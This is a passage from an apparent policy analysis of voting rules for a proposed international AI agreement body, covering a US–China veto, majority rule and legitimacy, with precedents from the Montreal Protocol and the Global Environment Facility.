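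The rule on access is the least controversial, because an agreement that is not yet in force cannot oblige anyone to admit inspectors. Each power therefore already has a veto over whether to admit them, which is likely to be the decision it cares about most. Both powers might still demand a veto over standards, which would shape later inspections of their own data centres. If so, conceding it would be less damaging than conceding a veto over everything. No organisation has tried this combination of rules, so the case for it rests on a judgement about which parts fit together.

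The permanent organisation could have stronger powers. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the Montreal Protocol's parties can use a double majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds even those who voted no. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and a decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice. An AI agreement would need a shorter timetable, because training methods improve so fast that a new limit would be badly out of date before it applied.

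### Whether a two-state veto recreates deadlock

A two-state veto would let either power block a decision that 39 other members supported, with little consequence for itself. Either could hold up the appointment of a director in order to win a concession on chip exports. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think both governments' consent is essential anyway.

That is a fair reply if the alternative is pure consensus, which gives the same power to everyone. For an illustration, suppose each power objects to one proposal in ten, each of the other 38 members objects to one in fifty, and they all decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is

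0.9² × 0.98³⁸ ≈ 0.38,

while the chance that neither power objects is 0.9² = 0.81. A proposal with two-thirds support would therefore get through about four times in five under the two-state veto and less than two times in five under consensus. Real objections tend to come in groups, because allies act together, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

The reply is much weaker if the alternative is a two-thirds vote. A power that lost such a vote could still withhold money or access, so it would keep a practical veto, but using it would be more visible and do that power more harm. This is a reason to limit the formal veto to the few subjects on which losing would make a power leave. Staff appointments, procedure and the carry-over budget are probably not among them.

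### Whether majority rule drives out the states that matter

Governments can retaliate when others override them. Kemp recounts that the final meeting of the 2012 climate conference adopted an agreement despite Russia's objections. The following year, Russia blocked the agenda of one of the convention's working bodies for two weeks while it demanded a discussion of how the parties made decisions. The conference had declared a consensus that did not exist, so this is partly evidence for holding a proper vote, but a government that lost a proper vote could retaliate in the same way.

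Kemp answers that losing a few members may be worthwhile. A smaller group could adopt stronger climate measures than those in a global agreement weakened to please the United States, and it could use access to carbon markets or finance to keep other countries in. This argument makes sense for climate, where one country's emissions cuts do some good even if another country makes none, but it fails for an AI agreement, because if either the United States or China left, the other would soon have to consider leaving too.

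Majority rule therefore seems safe for decisions on which a power could be outvoted without reconsidering its membership, and dangerous for decisions about its own facilities. We can only guess which decisions belong in each group until the United States and China say what they would accept. The two governments might also group them differently, since China could object to a technical standard that the United States regarded as routine.

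### Whether a small group can be legitimate

If a dozen governments ran the body, they would write rules that they later expected every government to follow. Other governments could reasonably refuse to apply standards they had no part in making, and the body's director would find it hard to ask them for access or information.

The Global Environment Facility saved time by starting small, and its members widened control later, when they needed other countries' cooperation. It began in 1991 as a three-year pilot controlled by the World Bank, about a year after France and Germany proposed money for it. Developing countries and environmental groups criticized the arrangement from the start. Under the new conventions on climate and biodiversity, countries agreed to use the facility only on an interim basis until it reformed. By 1994 it had a new council and the double majority.

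The council still has only 32 seats, but each represents a group of one or more countries. A council member casts the votes of all the countries in the group and may split them if those countries disagree. Every participating country can send an observer, and the facility pays the travel costs of council members from developing countries. But Jakobeit found that some of these members lacked the technical knowledge and support staff to use their seats well, which would be an even greater problem in a debate about chips.

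An AI body could follow the same path, with a small founding group, shared seats for other regions and a fixed date for reviewing its membership. The founding text would need to set that date. Rich countries reformed the facility because they could not protect forests and wildlife in developing countries without those countries' consent. The United States and China would need most other governments less, except those of chip-making countries, so they might never widen the group on their own initiative.
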